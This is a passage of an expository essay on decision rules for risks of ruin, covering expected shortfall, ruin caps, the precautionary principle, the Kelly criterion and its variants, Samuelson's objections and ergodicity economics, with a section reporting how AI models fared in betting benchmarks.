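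The main drawback is that expected shortfall is harder to check against experience. To test a value-at-risk forecast at the 2 percent level, a bank can count the days on which it lost more than the forecast, which should be about 20 in 1,000. To test expected shortfall, it also has to average the losses on those days, and a single huge loss may dominate the average. For value at risk, a statistician can score competing forecasts so that the true value does best on average. No such score exists for expected shortfall alone, but *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (2015) reports that one exists for the two measures together. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, still consider expected shortfall a good measure and suggest testing it indirectly, through value at risk at four different levels.

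*Robust Estimation and Inference for Expected Shortfall Regression with Many Regressors* (2022) warns that simple estimates of expected shortfall are sensitive to heavy-tailed data, which are common in insurance and finance. Emmer and colleagues are less worried about this in insurance, because very large claims are real losses rather than measurement errors, and insurers may record them more accurately than small ones. A firm releasing a new product has no past accidents to average, so it has to guess the harm. If it doubles its guess from $5,000 million to $10,000 million, the expected shortfall doubles too, while the probability of ruin stays at 1 percent. Ignoring the size of the harm therefore gives a ruin limit one advantage, because the firm needs to know only whether an accident would exhaust its reserve.

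### A cap or a price

One objection to a ruin limit is that the cut-off is arbitrary. With a cap of 2 percent, a firm may take a 1.99 percent risk of ruin to earn a dollar but not a 2.01 percent risk to earn a billion dollars. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, adds that no particular cap can be identified in advance as best for a given investor, and that a fixed cap violates two axioms of expected utility theory.

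One of these is independence, which requires that a preference between two plans stay the same when both are mixed with the same chance of a third outcome. Suppose that a firm caps its risk of ruin at 2 percent and can choose between a product with a 3 percent risk of ruin and an expected gain of $50 million, and a riskless plan that earns $1 million. Under the cap, it must take the riskless plan. Now suppose that the firm must choose before a coin toss decides whether it carries out its choice or does nothing. The product's risk is now 1.5 percent, which is under the cap, and its expected gain is $25 million, compared with $0.5 million for the riskless plan, so the firm chooses the product. If the coin then lands in favor of going ahead, the risk is back at 3 percent and the cap forbids the release.

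Arzac also gives an example in which capping the chance of ruin leads to a poor portfolio. An investor who will accept a 55 percent chance of ruin gets a portfolio with an expected final wealth of 0.97. Two other portfolios offer 0.89 with a 35 percent chance of ruin and 1.12 with a 75 percent chance. Choosing between these two by coin toss gives the same 55 percent chance of ruin but a higher expected wealth of about 1.005.

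Supporters of caps, as Arzac reports, concede that the choice of cap may depend on how much extra gain a looser one would bring. Arzac suggests working out the best option at every possible cap and then choosing among the results. Harry Markowitz had shown what that choice must look like for someone who cares only about expected wealth and the probability of ruin and who accepts the axioms. Such a person maximises

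expected wealth − c × probability of ruin,

where c is a fixed penalty for ruin, on top of the money lost. The corresponding utility function is a straight line with a sudden drop at the point of ruin.

In the example, the first month of safety work is worth its cost to the firm if c is above about $477 million, and four months are best if c is between roughly $4,700 million and $9,500 million. A penalty in that second range, which includes the outside harm of $4,900 million, therefore leads to the same decision as a cap of 0.1 percent. If the accident would do only $101 million of harm, the outside harm is $1 million, and a firm that charged itself that penalty would release today. So a penalty can be adjusted to the harm, which fixes the cap's worst fault, but someone has to estimate the harm first. A regulator who cannot get agreement on that estimate may still get agreement on a cap.

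Another objection to giving survival strict priority is that it sacrifices any gain for even a tiny reduction in risk. If the debt-free firm had to release the product eventually, the strict lexicographic rule would require at least 32 months of safety work, costing $96 million, to earn $20 million. The 32nd month would lower the risk from about one in 215 billion to one in 430 billion.

Roumasset's "safe enough" level prevents this, but survival still takes strict priority when the risk is above that level. With a level of 0.1 percent, the farmer or firm must still prefer a 0.19 percent risk with a gain of one dollar to a 0.20 percent risk with a gain of $1,000 million. A rule that *Withdrawal Success Optimization* credits to Levy and Levy (2009) avoids the problem by maximising a weighted average of ordinary utility and the probability of staying above the disaster level. Like Arzac's penalty,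 it trades survival off against other gains instead of giving it strict priority.

### Precaution when every option is risky

Another objection is that every option carries some risk of ruin. A firm that abandons its product may still lose its reserve to fraud or a lawsuit. If those risks already total 0.2 percent a year, a cap of 0.1 percent on total risk rules out every option, including doing nothing. The firm could instead cap only the risk that a new action adds, but for the indebted firm, doing nothing adds risk. Roumasset makes the same point about poor farmers, whose traditional methods may be less likely than new ones to bring in enough to live on.

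This objection matters most for the precautionary principle of Taleb and colleagues, the strongest case for refusing any risk of ruin. Their argument has five premises.

1. Some actions could cause ruin that spreads through a whole system and that nobody can reverse.
2. Anyone who keeps taking a small risk of ruin will eventually be ruined, so even a small risk should count as if ruin were inevitable.
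3. The harm of such ruin is infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh any probability of it.
4. Evidence of the danger comes too late, because the first failure is also the last.
5. Nobody needs to take such risks, since normal activity does not carry them.

They conclude that whoever proposes such an action must show with near-certainty that it is safe, and that otherwise it should not go ahead.

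The second premise is true of a constant risk that people keep taking, such as the repeated releases. Taleb and colleagues argue that if one exposure seems reasonable, the next will too. But someone may accept one exposure for an exceptional benefit and refuse the next, in which case the risk does not build up.

The fourth premise is harder to dispute. Taleb and colleagues compare a clean record to surviving a round of Russian roulette, which doesn't prove that the game is safe. They also argue that when ruin is possible, greater uncertainty calls for more caution because it makes extreme outcomes more likely. People who distrust scientific models of a danger often conclude instead that they can ignore it.

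The third and fifth premises do not fit together well. If any probability of an infinite harm outweighs every benefit, then doing nothing is acceptable only if its own probability of ruin is exactly zero. Taleb and colleagues call the natural risks to the planet "practically of probability zero", because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years, though only a planet that survived could have observers to count them. They also mention mass extinctions, possibly from meteorites and volcanoes, at intervals of millions of years. A very small probability times an infinite harm is still infinite, so acting and not acting are equally bad. To avoid this result, they have to treat some probabilities as small enough to ignore, which amounts to a ruin limit with a very low cap.

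They do respond to several versions of the claim that inaction can be ruinous. They answer the objection that such a principle would forbid crossing the road by saying that people look before they cross, and that one pedestrian's death does not spread to everyone else. The principle covers only harm to a whole system, so they leave small amounts of nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis but apply the principle to genetically modified crops, which can spread.

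Advocates of those crops warn of famine without them. Taleb and colleagues compare this to urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty. They blame hunger on bad economic and agricultural policy, and say that the corn the United States turns into ethanol could feed two-thirds of a billion people. This may be a good answer about famine, but only if there is a safer way to feed people. They also prefer removing the cause of a threat to adding a new intervention, because interventions tend to create new dangers. That is sensible advice when people are causing the threat, but it doesn't help with an asteroid heading for Earth, because no human activity is causing the danger.

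The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a more limited form of precaution in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He took from John Rawls three conditions under which maximin is a reasonable rule:

- the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities;
- they care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the other options have outcomes they cannot accept.

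Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic, so that a far-fetched disaster cannot block a harmless plan.

The release in the example does not meet the first condition, because the firm knows that the risk is 1 percent. If that number were an unsupported guess, and the firm could easily do without the $20 million, Gardiner's conditions would support abandoning the product. They would not apply to the indebted firm, which has no guaranteed minimum because it closes if it does nothing.

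### Does irreversible failure force survival to come first?

All the rules so far assume that survival comes first. Kirk claims to derive this priority from the problem that a game which ends on failure defines no value for the time afterward. To avoid assuming such a value, Kirk ranks strategies by their chances of surviving past the first period, then the second, and so on. Kirk compares what the strategies earn on average when they survive forever only if all these chances are equal.

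Kirk derives this from three requirements. The ranking must not depend on the payoffs an analyst assigns to outcomes after failure. Two strategies must rank equally if both can survive and their histories follow the same pattern when they do. Strategies with identical chances of survival must rank by their expected payoff given survival.

The first requirement rules out any finite penalty for failure, such as Arzac's, so it settles much of the question in advance. Even so, the three requirements together do not ensure that a rule puts survival first. A reckless rule that ranks strategies only by what they earn if the firm survives meets all three. Under that rule the firm would release today, because a surviving firm earns $20 million, and it would do the same if the risk were 90 percent. Kirk's theorem allows this rule because the theorem gives priority to some function of the time of failure,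 and that function may be a constant, in which case survival does not affect the ranking.

The second requirement also conflicts with the ranking it is meant to support. Suppose one firm abandons the product, while another abandons it with probability one half and otherwise destroys itself. If both survive, their histories are identical, so the requirement ranks the two strategies equally, but Kirk's ranking puts the first far ahead. Restricting the requirement to strategies with equal chances of survival would remove the contradiction, but the reckless rule would still pass.

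The priority of survival therefore has to come from a further assumption. Some of Kirk's later results rest explicitly on the assumption that even the smallest advantage in survival outweighs any difference in gain. Kirk grants that those who reject one of the conditions have coherent alternatives, including bounded utility functions and rules with a threshold. Another result connects the ranking to ordinary expected utility in the limit as the penalty for failure grows without bound. This limit is Arzac's formula with an infinite c, and the logarithm of wealth also imposes an infinite penalty at zero.

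Comparing one period at a time can also favor a strategy that is far more likely to fail overall. Suppose one strategy has a 0.1 percent chance of failing in the first month and is safe afterward, while another is safe in the first month but has a 99 percent chance of failing in the second. Kirk's ranking places the second strategy higher because the first month alone decides the comparison. Kirk allows other measures of survival in place of the month-by-month list, and a firm that used its probability of lasting ten years would choose the first strategy.

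## The growth-rate criterion

The survival rules mostly determine whether a firm should release at all. If the firm can also choose how much of its reserve to expose, it can stake only part each time, so that no single failure takes everything. Under the growth-rate criterion, the firm stakes the share that makes its wealth grow fastest over a long series of bets. This rule is also called the Kelly criterion, after John Kelly, the Bell Labs researcher who proposed it in 1956.

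To apply the criterion, suppose the firm can release to any number of customers. Each dollar it exposes earns 20 cents if the release succeeds, which has probability 0.99, and is lost if the release fails. Exposing the full $100 million would earn the original $20 million. A failure costs the firm nothing more than the money exposed and harms nobody else. The criterion rules out the original release entirely because it can't be scaled down.

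### From multiplying to adding

A firm that reinvests has more at stake after a success and less after a failure, so its results multiply. If it starts with $100 million and gains 20 percent, it has $120 million. If it then loses 20 percent, it has $96 million, which is 4 percent less than it started with, even though the two changes average zero.

Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. The natural logarithms of 1.2 and 0.8 are 0.182 and −0.223, which add up to −0.041, the logarithm of 0.96. This helps because the average of many independent random numbers approaches its expected value, while their product does not.

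Let f be the share of its wealth that the actor stakes each time, b the gain per dollar staked, p the probability of success and q = 1 − p the probability of failure. A success multiplies wealth by 1 + bf and a failure multiplies it by 1 − f. An actor that starts with W_0 and has S successes and F failures in n bets ends with

W_n = W_0 × (1 + bf)^S × (1 − f)^F.

Taking logarithms and dividing by n gives

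(1/n) × ln(W_n / W_0) = (S/n) × ln(1 + bf) + (F/n) × ln(1 − f).

Over many bets S/n approaches p and F/n approaches q, so the right-hand side approaches the growth rate

g(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + q ln(1 − f).

At the best share, a slightly larger stake adds as much growth through successes as it removes through failures:

pb / (1 + bf) = q / (1 − f).

Multiplying out gives pb − pbf = q + qbf. Because p + q = 1, this simplifies to pb − q = bf, and so

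f = p − q/b.

The slope of g falls as f rises, so this is the only peak. If the formula gives zero or less, the bet has no positive expected gain and the actor should stake nothing.

For the scalable release, f = 0.99 − 0.01/0.2 = 0.94. The firm exposes $94 million of its first $100 million and holds back $6 million. Its growth rate is about 0.142 per release, so its wealth typically grows by about 15 percent each time and doubles roughly every five releases.

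A firm that maximised expected value would expose all its wealth in every release. After 100 releases, its average wealth would be about 2.6 times that of the Kelly firm, but in 63 percent of cases it would have nothing. The average would come entirely from the 37 percent of cases in which no release had failed.

### What the theorems promise

Cherubini (2025), in *Betting Around the Clock Time Change and Long Term Model Risk*, credits the rigorous proofs to Leo Breiman (1961) and Edward Thorp (1969). If an actor maximizes its long-run growth rate, knows the odds, and keeps getting favorable bets, then with probability one its wealth eventually outgrows that of anyone using an essentially different strategy, by a factor that increases without limit. Breiman also showed that no other strategy reaches a very distant wealth target appreciably sooner on average. These results do not establish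 that an actor should want the fastest long-run growth, and the economist Paul Samuelson was the best-known dissenter from that view.

The advantage of staking the Kelly share can take many bets to appear. For an even-money bet on heads with a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, the Kelly share is 20 percent. After 300 tosses, someone who has staked 20 percent each time still has about a one in five chance of being behind someone who staked 10 percent on the same tosses.

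The Kelly bettor never goes exactly broke, because she never bets all her money. This assumes she can divide her money as finely as she likes and needs no minimum to continue. Two failures in a row would leave the release firm with $360,000 of its $100 million, and it would probably have closed by then.

The theorems also do not rule out deep losses along the way. In *On Kelly Betting*, Hsieh and Barmish (2017) consider an even-money bet that wins 99 percent of the time. The Kelly share is 98 percent, so a single loss takes 98 percent of the bettor's wealth, and the chance of at least one loss over 252 bets is 92 percent. Each failure of the scalable release takes 94 percent of the firm's current wealth, and the firm then needs 17 successes in a row to recover.

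### Betting too much

The table shows the 60 percent coin again, for a bettor who starts with $25 and makes 300 tosses. The last column gives her median final wealth, which is what she has if exactly 180 tosses land heads.

| Share staked each time | Growth rate per toss | Median wealth after 300 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.015 | $2,279 |
| 20 percent (Kelly) | 0.020 | $10,505 |
| 30 percent | 0.015 | $2,087 |
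| 40 percent | −0.002 | $12 |
| 50 percent | −0.034 | Less than a tenth of a cent |

All of these bets are in her favor, and her average wealth rises with the stake. But her typical wealth shrinks if she stakes about 39 percent or more. Stakes of 10 and 30 percent give nearly the same growth, yet three losses in a row cost her 27 percent of her money at the lower stake and 66 percent at the higher one. Betting too little can at worst reduce growth to zero, while overbetting can push it below zero without limit.

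Thorp proved that a bettor who stakes less than the share of wealth at which growth reaches zero will eventually pass any wealth target, while one who stakes more will eventually fall below any floor above zero. He counted that fall as ruin even though the bettor's wealth never reaches exactly zero. In an example that Cherubini uses, with a 53 percent chance of winning an even-money bet, the Kelly share is 6 percent and the zero-growth share is about 12 percent. For small edges, the zero-growth share is close to twice the Kelly share.

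When the possible loss is rare and large, the growth rate can stay positive at much higher exposure. The release firm's growth rate is positive as long as the firm holds back at least about $1.45 of its $100 million. If the firm exposes 99.9 percent, its growth rate is still 0.111, but a failure would leave it with only $100,000. A growth rate well above zero is therefore no evidence that the firm could survive a failure.

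A common shortcut for estimating the Kelly share, dividing the average return by the average squared return, also fails when losses are rare. Hsieh and Barmish apply it to a bet that gains 15 percent of the stake with probability 0.95 and loses 95 percent of it otherwise. The shortcut gives a stake of 143 percent of wealth. A bettor who reduces this to 100 percent has a growth rate of −0.017, compared with 0.040 at the true Kelly share of 67 percent. For the scalable release the shortcut gives 379 percent, and a firm that reduced this to 100 percent would lose everything at the first failure.

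### Getting the odds wrong

A bettor who follows Kelly's formula exactly will still overbet if she overestimates her chances. If she thinks the 60 percent coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, she stakes 40 percent of her bankroll on each toss and slowly loses money.

Kelly came to the rule through information theory, which gives a precise account of such mistakes. Suppose the odds are fair, in the sense that the probabilities they imply add up to exactly 1, and the bettor sizes her stakes by her own probabilities. Her growth rate is then

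(distance of the odds from the truth) − (distance of her beliefs from the truth).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(true probability / stated probability), weighted by the true probabilities. For this coin, the 50 percent chance of heads implied by even-money odds is 0.0201 from the truth, and a belief of 70 percent is 0.0226 from it. The difference is −0.002, as in the table. To make money, she has to be more accurate than the odds, not just right that the coin favors heads.

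For the release firm, exposing 94 percent would produce no growth if the true risk of failure were 5.8 percent instead of 1 percent. A run of early successes might not reveal the mistake.

### Staking less than the formula says

The usual remedy is *fractional Kelly*, staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. When each bet is small, half Kelly keeps about three quarters of the growth and cuts the chance of ever falling to half of one's starting wealth from 1/2 to 1/8. Quarter Kelly keeps about 44 percent of the growth and brings that chance below 1 percent. For the release, half Kelly keeps only 58 percent of the growth, because growth there rises almost in proportion to the stake. But it exposes only 47 percent of the firm's money, so a failure leaves the firm with just over half.

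Designers of automated traders also use fractional Kelly. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI agents in financial markets, reports that most implementations use it because full Kelly is fragile when estimates are off. The trading agent in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount in prediction markets, where people bet on future events, because its probabilities are estimates. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) found that full Kelly gave particularly variable returns in these markets. Full Kelly sizes bets as if any disagreement between the forecaster and the market were a real advantage, so it leads to large bets on disagreements that are only errors.

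Half and quarter Kelly are rules of thumb. A *drawdown limit* instead sets the size of the bet by the largest drawdown, or drop in wealth from a peak to a later low, that the actor is willing to risk. In the bet with the 15 percent gain, Hsieh and Barmish put the expected worst drawdown at 90 percent under full Kelly. To keep it to 20 percent, the bettor has to cut the share of her wealth she bets from 67 percent to about 10 percent, which leaves her with less than a quarter of the growth.

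Another version limits the chance of ever falling below a given fraction of present wealth. Long (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly for Mutually Exclusive Outcomes*, credits the approach to Busseti, Ryu and Boyd. If M is the factor by which one bet multiplies wealth, the actor maximises growth subject to

E[M^(−λ)] ≤ 1.

The chance of ever falling to a fraction α of the starting amount is then at most α^λ. As with the insurer's bound on ruin, this holds because the average of wealth^(−λ) cannot rise, so wealth can rarely become very small. Suppose the release firm wants at most a 10 percent chance of ever losing half its present reserve. That requires λ = 3.32, so the firm should expose about 65 percent, which gives a growth rate of 0.11. The bound is cautious, since the firm's actual chance of losing half would be about 3 percent. Under full Kelly the chance is about 13 percent.

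Long shows that when a bookmaker's prices include a profit margin, such a limit normally changes how much a bettor stakes on each outcome but not which outcomes she backs. If she backs the wrong outcomes because her probabilities are wrong, she will normally still back them under the limit.

In *robust Kelly*, the actor names a range of probabilities it considers possible and maximises growth under the worst of them. Sun and Boyd (2018), in *Distributional Robust Kelly Gambling*, tested this on a simulated race of 20 horses in which each outcome's probability could be up to 26 percent higher or lower than its estimate.

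| | Ordinary Kelly | Robust Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Growth if the estimates are right | 4.3 percent | 2.2 percent |
| Growth in the worst case for that bettor | −2.2 percent | 0.7 percent |

With only two outcomes, the robust bettor uses the most pessimistic probability in the range. If the release firm knows only that its risk of failure is at most 5 percent, it exposes 70 percent. Its growth rate is then 0.118 if the risk is really 1 percent and 0.064 if it is 5 percent, compared with 0.142 and 0.023 for a firm that exposes 94 percent. But the firm has to choose the range itself, and for a new kind of product it may have little basis for ruling out a risk of 10 percent.

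Cherubini argues that when market activity speeds up and slows down at random, full Kelly stakes are too large even if the odds are estimated correctly. In his version of the 53 percent bet, growth reaches zero at a stake of about 8 percent instead of 12, and the best stake falls from 6 percent to about 4. This doesn't contradict Breiman, because Cherubini measures growth differently. In this example, his measure ranks stakes exactly as a more risk-averse utility function would.

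### Proebsting's paradox

A Kelly bettor can also overbet when the terms of a bet improve after she has made it. Todd Proebsting described the problem to Thorp, who published it in 2008. Suppose a gambler has an even chance of winning a bet that pays 2 to 1, and she stakes 25 percent of her wealth, the Kelly amount. Before the result is known, she is allowed to bet more on the same outcome at 5 to 1. To maximise the expected logarithm of her wealth from there, she adds 22.5 percent of her original wealth. Her total stake is then 47.5 percent, though she would have staked only 40 percent if the better odds had been available from the start.

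Thorp extended this to a gambler who receives offers of 2 to 1, then 4 to 1, then 8 to 1 and so on without end. She first stakes 25 percent of her money, and each later stake is three quarters of the one before. The stakes add up to everything she has, so she has a 50 percent chance of losing it all, even though she followed the Kelly rule at every step.

Her mistake is to treat each offer as if it were the last. If she had known there was an even chance of a 5 to 1 offer, the best plan would have been to stake nothing at 2 to 1 and wait. Aaron Brown, who writes on finance, gave another explanation, which is that the bet she already holds loses value when the odds improve, since anyone can now buy a better one. In the first example she could sell it back only at a loss of 12.5 percent of her wealth, so she is poorer before she makes the second bet.

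A firm could make the same mistake with a product whose expected profits keep rising. If it commits more money after each piece of good news, it may eventually stake nearly its whole reserve on a single uncertain outcome.

### People with a biased coin

In *Rational Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2016), Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour, enough time for about 300 tosses, to bet on a simulated coin. Most were students of economics or finance, or young professionals at finance firms. They knew that the coin landed heads 60 percent of the time, and they could bet any stake at even money. Each person could take home at most $250.

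The cap makes the best stake smaller than Kelly's 20 percent, because winnings above $250 are worth nothing. A player who bet 12 percent each time would have had a 95 percent chance of reaching the cap and an average payout of about $242. The players averaged $91. Of these players, 21 percent reached the cap and 28 percent lost everything. Eighteen of the 61 players bet their whole balance on a single toss, and about two thirds bet on tails at some point.

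Unlike a company making a release, these players knew the exact odds and could bet as little as they liked. But they were playing with money they had just received, and going broke meant only losing a chance at $250, so they might have been more careful with their own savings. The bets on tails are harder to excuse, because no attitude to risk makes it sensible to bet on the side they knew was less likely to come up.

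### AI models in a betting market

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models the harder task of finding favorable bets for themselves. Each model started with a nominal £100,000 and bet on matches through the 2023–24 English Premier League season. It had decades of match results, detailed player statistics and past odds, and it could write and run its own forecasting programs, but it had no internet access. After each matchday it received the results and new data. It had to place at least one bet every matchday, of as little as a penny. Its score was the change in the logarithm of its money.

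Five models each played the season five times. The last column shows how much worse their probabilities were than the bookmaker's on the bets they made, measured by log loss. Log loss is a penalty for giving a low probability to what happened.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Extra log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0.016 |
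| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 0.080 |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six ended with nothing. Averaging the money understates how bad those six runs were. The benchmark's own score is logarithmic, so a single run that ends at zero gives a model an average of minus infinity, and the last three models tie at the bottom. The difference between the top two models was not statistically significant.

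The losses came mainly from poor forecasting. All five models were less accurate than the odds, which also included a bookmaker's margin of about 5 percent. A bettor in that position has no edge, so Kelly's formula gives a stake of zero. One GPT-5.4 run concluded this from its own results and cut its bets to pennies for the rest of the season, but most of the others kept betting as though they had an edge.

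Poor control of stakes made the losses worse. Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking in its reasoning, but in nine runs the model placed bets with no principled way of sizing them, and in seven it wrote code for the Kelly formula and never used it. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct quarter-Kelly function but repeatedly misformatted its commands. It then accidentally staked about £114,000, or 98 percent of its money, on a match between Burnley and Luton.

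Better strategies were possible with the same data. A person with two years of experience building football models made 5.1 percent on 39 bets, though the strategy had a 38 percent chance of losing money by that person's own probabilities. A deep-learning researcher new to betting lost 4.3 percent. A standard statistical model from the 1990s lost 15.4 percent, which was better than three of the five AI models. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the experts' scoring guide for good strategies, its average loss across three further runs was only 0.7 percent. These results come from a single season, which each human played only once.

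The season's results may also have been in the models' training data. In its reasoning, GPT-5.4 recalled the score of one match, then wrote that it had to rely on its forecasting model instead. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) avoided this problem by having four AI agents bet on a tournament that had not yet taken place. Three made money. All the agents' profits came from bets that agreed with the market, except for the net profit on five long shots by Grok. Claude bet against the market 58 percent of the time and was the only agent to lose money overall.

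The agents also sized their bets very differently. Gemini staked an average of $84 of a possible $100, and its balance swung the most. Grok's stakes had a correlation of 0.85 with its confidence, which the study describes as Kelly-like. But the Kelly stake depends on the advantage over the odds, and a near-certain favorite may offer none. Grok's stakes had a correlation of only 0.13 with the advantage it claimed.

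## Whether long-run growth is the right goal

The theorems about the Kelly share describe what will happen to a bettor's wealth. Deriving advice from them requires a further premise about what the actor should want. The full argument follows.

1. The actor will face a long series of similar choices, each of which multiplies its wealth by some factor.
2. In a long enough series, the policy with the highest growth rate is almost certain to end ahead of any clearly different policy.
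3. An actor should follow the policy that is almost certain to end ahead.

So the actor should maximise growth. Paul Samuelson accepted the theorem in the second premise and spent decades attacking the third.

### Samuelson's objection

In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), Samuelson concedes that someone who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth will beat him "with odds that go to one" as the number of plays grows. He saw this as no reason to do the same, because he had his own tastes for risk. He had already explained the mistake in *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971). People see that the growth-maximiser will almost certainly be richer and infer that her expected utility must be higher, or nearly as high as it can be. But expected utility also depends on how much she loses in the unlikely cases.

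A two-round example from Samuelson's letters to the finance professor William Ziemba, described in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016), illustrates the point. Dick and Harriet each start with $100, and each dollar they invest becomes $4 or 25 cents with equal probability. Dick maximises the expected logarithm of his wealth, so he invests half his money each round. Harriet is more cautious. Her utility function is −1/wealth, so she invests two ninths of hers.

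| Result | Probability | Dick | Harriet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wins | 25 percent | $625 | $278 |
| One win, one loss | 50 percent | $156 | $139 |
| Two losses | 25 percent | $39 | $69 |

Dick finishes ahead three times out of four, and over 100 rounds his chance of being ahead rises to about 96 percent. But by Harriet's utility function, his plan is worth exactly as much as keeping the $100 and not playing, because she weighs the $39 outcome so heavily. Her own plan is worth as much to her as a certain $123.

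More rounds make this worse. After ten, Dick's plan is still worth $100 to Harriet, while her own is worth about $287. For her, switching to his plan is equivalent to losing a tenth of her money every round. Samuelson's third investor, Tom, is bolder than Dick. He has Cramer's square-root utility and wants to invest everything each time. For him too, following Dick's plan is equivalent to losing a tenth of his money every round.

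Samuelson's *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963) gives another argument against choosing whichever plan will probably end ahead, which is that this rule can rank plans in a circle. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely, and plan A pays $3, $1 and $2 in them, plan B pays $2, $3 and $1, and plan C pays $1, $2 and $3. A beats B two times out of three, B beats C two times out of three, and C beats A two times out of three. Growth rates can't produce such a circle, because they are numbers that can be put in order. But then choosing the plan with the highest growth rate needs a better justification than that it will probably end ahead.

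### What the defenders say

Ziemba, who has used Kelly betting himself, agrees that Samuelson's points are correct. He replies that supporters never claimed one policy could maximise every utility function, and that Kelly betting is still very useful. He cites a simulation that he and Donald Hausch ran 1,000 times, in which a bettor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets at various odds, each with an average profit of 14 percent of the stake.

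| | Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Median final wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Lowest final wealth | $18 | $145 |
| Runs ending above $1,000 | 870 | 954 |
| Runs ending above $100,000 | 166 | 1 |

A reader could reasonably prefer either column, which is more or less what Samuelson was saying.

According to Ziemba, Harry Markowitz thought the answer depends on whether the investor's utility, as the series gets longer, depends on final wealth or on the rate of growth achieved. If it depends on final wealth, Samuelson is right, and the utility Harriet would get from Dick's plan never approaches what she gets from her own. If it depends on the growth rate, maximising the expected logarithm is the best policy in the limit. Over a long series, Dick's money is very likely to grow by close to 25 percent a round and Harriet's by close to 18 percent. Someone who cares about the rate can therefore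 ignore the bad cases, because they become so rare, but someone who cares about final wealth can't, because those cases also become worse.

People spend wealth, so it is hard to see why an investor would care about its long-run growth rate for its own sake. Markowitz himself thought the theorem only made it fair to say that one portfolio "does better" in the long run. He did not think it determined what an investor with a finite life and bills to pay should do.

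David Luenberger considered investors who care only about results over an infinite future, not over any finite period. Such investors must rank policies by the average logarithm of the return, or by some trade-off between that average and the logarithm's variance. These preferences are consistent, but they would be strange for anyone who expects to retire, since that person depends on results over a finite period. The theorem may also be of little practical use until the series of returns is very long. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* (1993) finds that the time needed is short when risk is low and can be "quite long" in risky cases such as business ventures.

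A more recent attempt at peace comes from Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim (2025), in *A resource theory of gambling*. They extend Kelly's analysis to a finite number of bets, including one. A gambler sets a target return and looks for the bets that give her the best chance of reaching it. If p is the true probability of an outcome and o is the probability implied by fair odds, she should stake a share of her money on that outcome proportional to

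p^η × o^(1 − η).

The gambler's attitude to risk determines η. Setting η to 1 gives Kelly's bets, and setting it to 0 gives bets that match the odds and carry no risk. For the coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, η = 1/2 gives a net stake of about 10 percent, the same as Harriet's, instead of Kelly's 20. Arcos and colleagues say this resolves the old dispute, but it seems to favour Samuelson, since it makes the growth-maximiser one gambler among many, whose goal the others have no special reason to adopt.

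The warning against overbetting still holds for anyone at least as risk-averse as Dick, because such a person has no reason to stake more than the Kelly share. It doesn't apply to Tom, who is less risk-averse and stakes more.

### The time-average argument

Ole Peters, a physicist at the London Mathematical Laboratory, has tried to defend long-run growth as a goal without appealing to anyone's preferences. His school of thought is called *ergodicity economics*, and its standard example is a coin flip that multiplies wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails.

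The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5 percent a round. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 0.9, so the typical factor per round is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.95. After two rounds, a player who began with $100 has $225, $90, $90 or $36. The average is $110.25, yet she has lost money in three cases out of four. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,150, the median is 52 cents, and she has about a 14 percent chance of being ahead.

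A process is *ergodic* if one player's average over a very long time equals the average across a very large number of players at one moment. Rolling a die is ergodic, since one person who rolls 6,000 times and 6,000 people who each roll once will both average close to 3.5. Wealth in the coin game is not ergodic, because a few extremely lucky players raise the average across the crowd, and a single player who keeps going has almost no chance of being one of them.

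Peters proposes finding an ergodic quantity and maximising it. For the coin, this is the change in the logarithm of wealth, which averages −0.053 a round whether one follows a single player over time or takes the mean across many players, so the player should refuse to stake everything. If each toss instead added $50 or took away $40, the change in wealth itself would be ergodic, and she should go by expected value. On this view, the shape of the utility function comes from how wealth changes over time, not from psychology.

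In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011), Peters notes that his formula for multiplicative gambles is mathematically equivalent to Bernoulli's logarithm, but he thinks Bernoulli reached it for the wrong reason. Bernoulli was willing to accept Cramer's square root as an alternative, which can't be interpreted as a growth rate in the same way. Peters also complains that if any utility function is acceptable, people can choose one that justifies recklessness.

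The finance teaching site Fight Finance describes a gamble from Samuelson's 1971 paper that turns each dollar into $2.70 or 30 cents with equal probability. Someone with square-root utility who had to stake either all or none of her wealth would stake all of it every time. After 50 rounds, her median wealth would be about half a percent of what she began with. Her choice is still consistent with expected utility theory if she really values the tiny chance of a vast fortune that much.

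### What the critics dispute

Much of the argument over ergodicity economics comes from mixing up a mathematical claim, a claim about how people behave and a claim about how they should choose. The mathematical claim is not in doubt. When gains and losses multiply repeatedly, the average result diverges from the typical one, as Samuelson knew.

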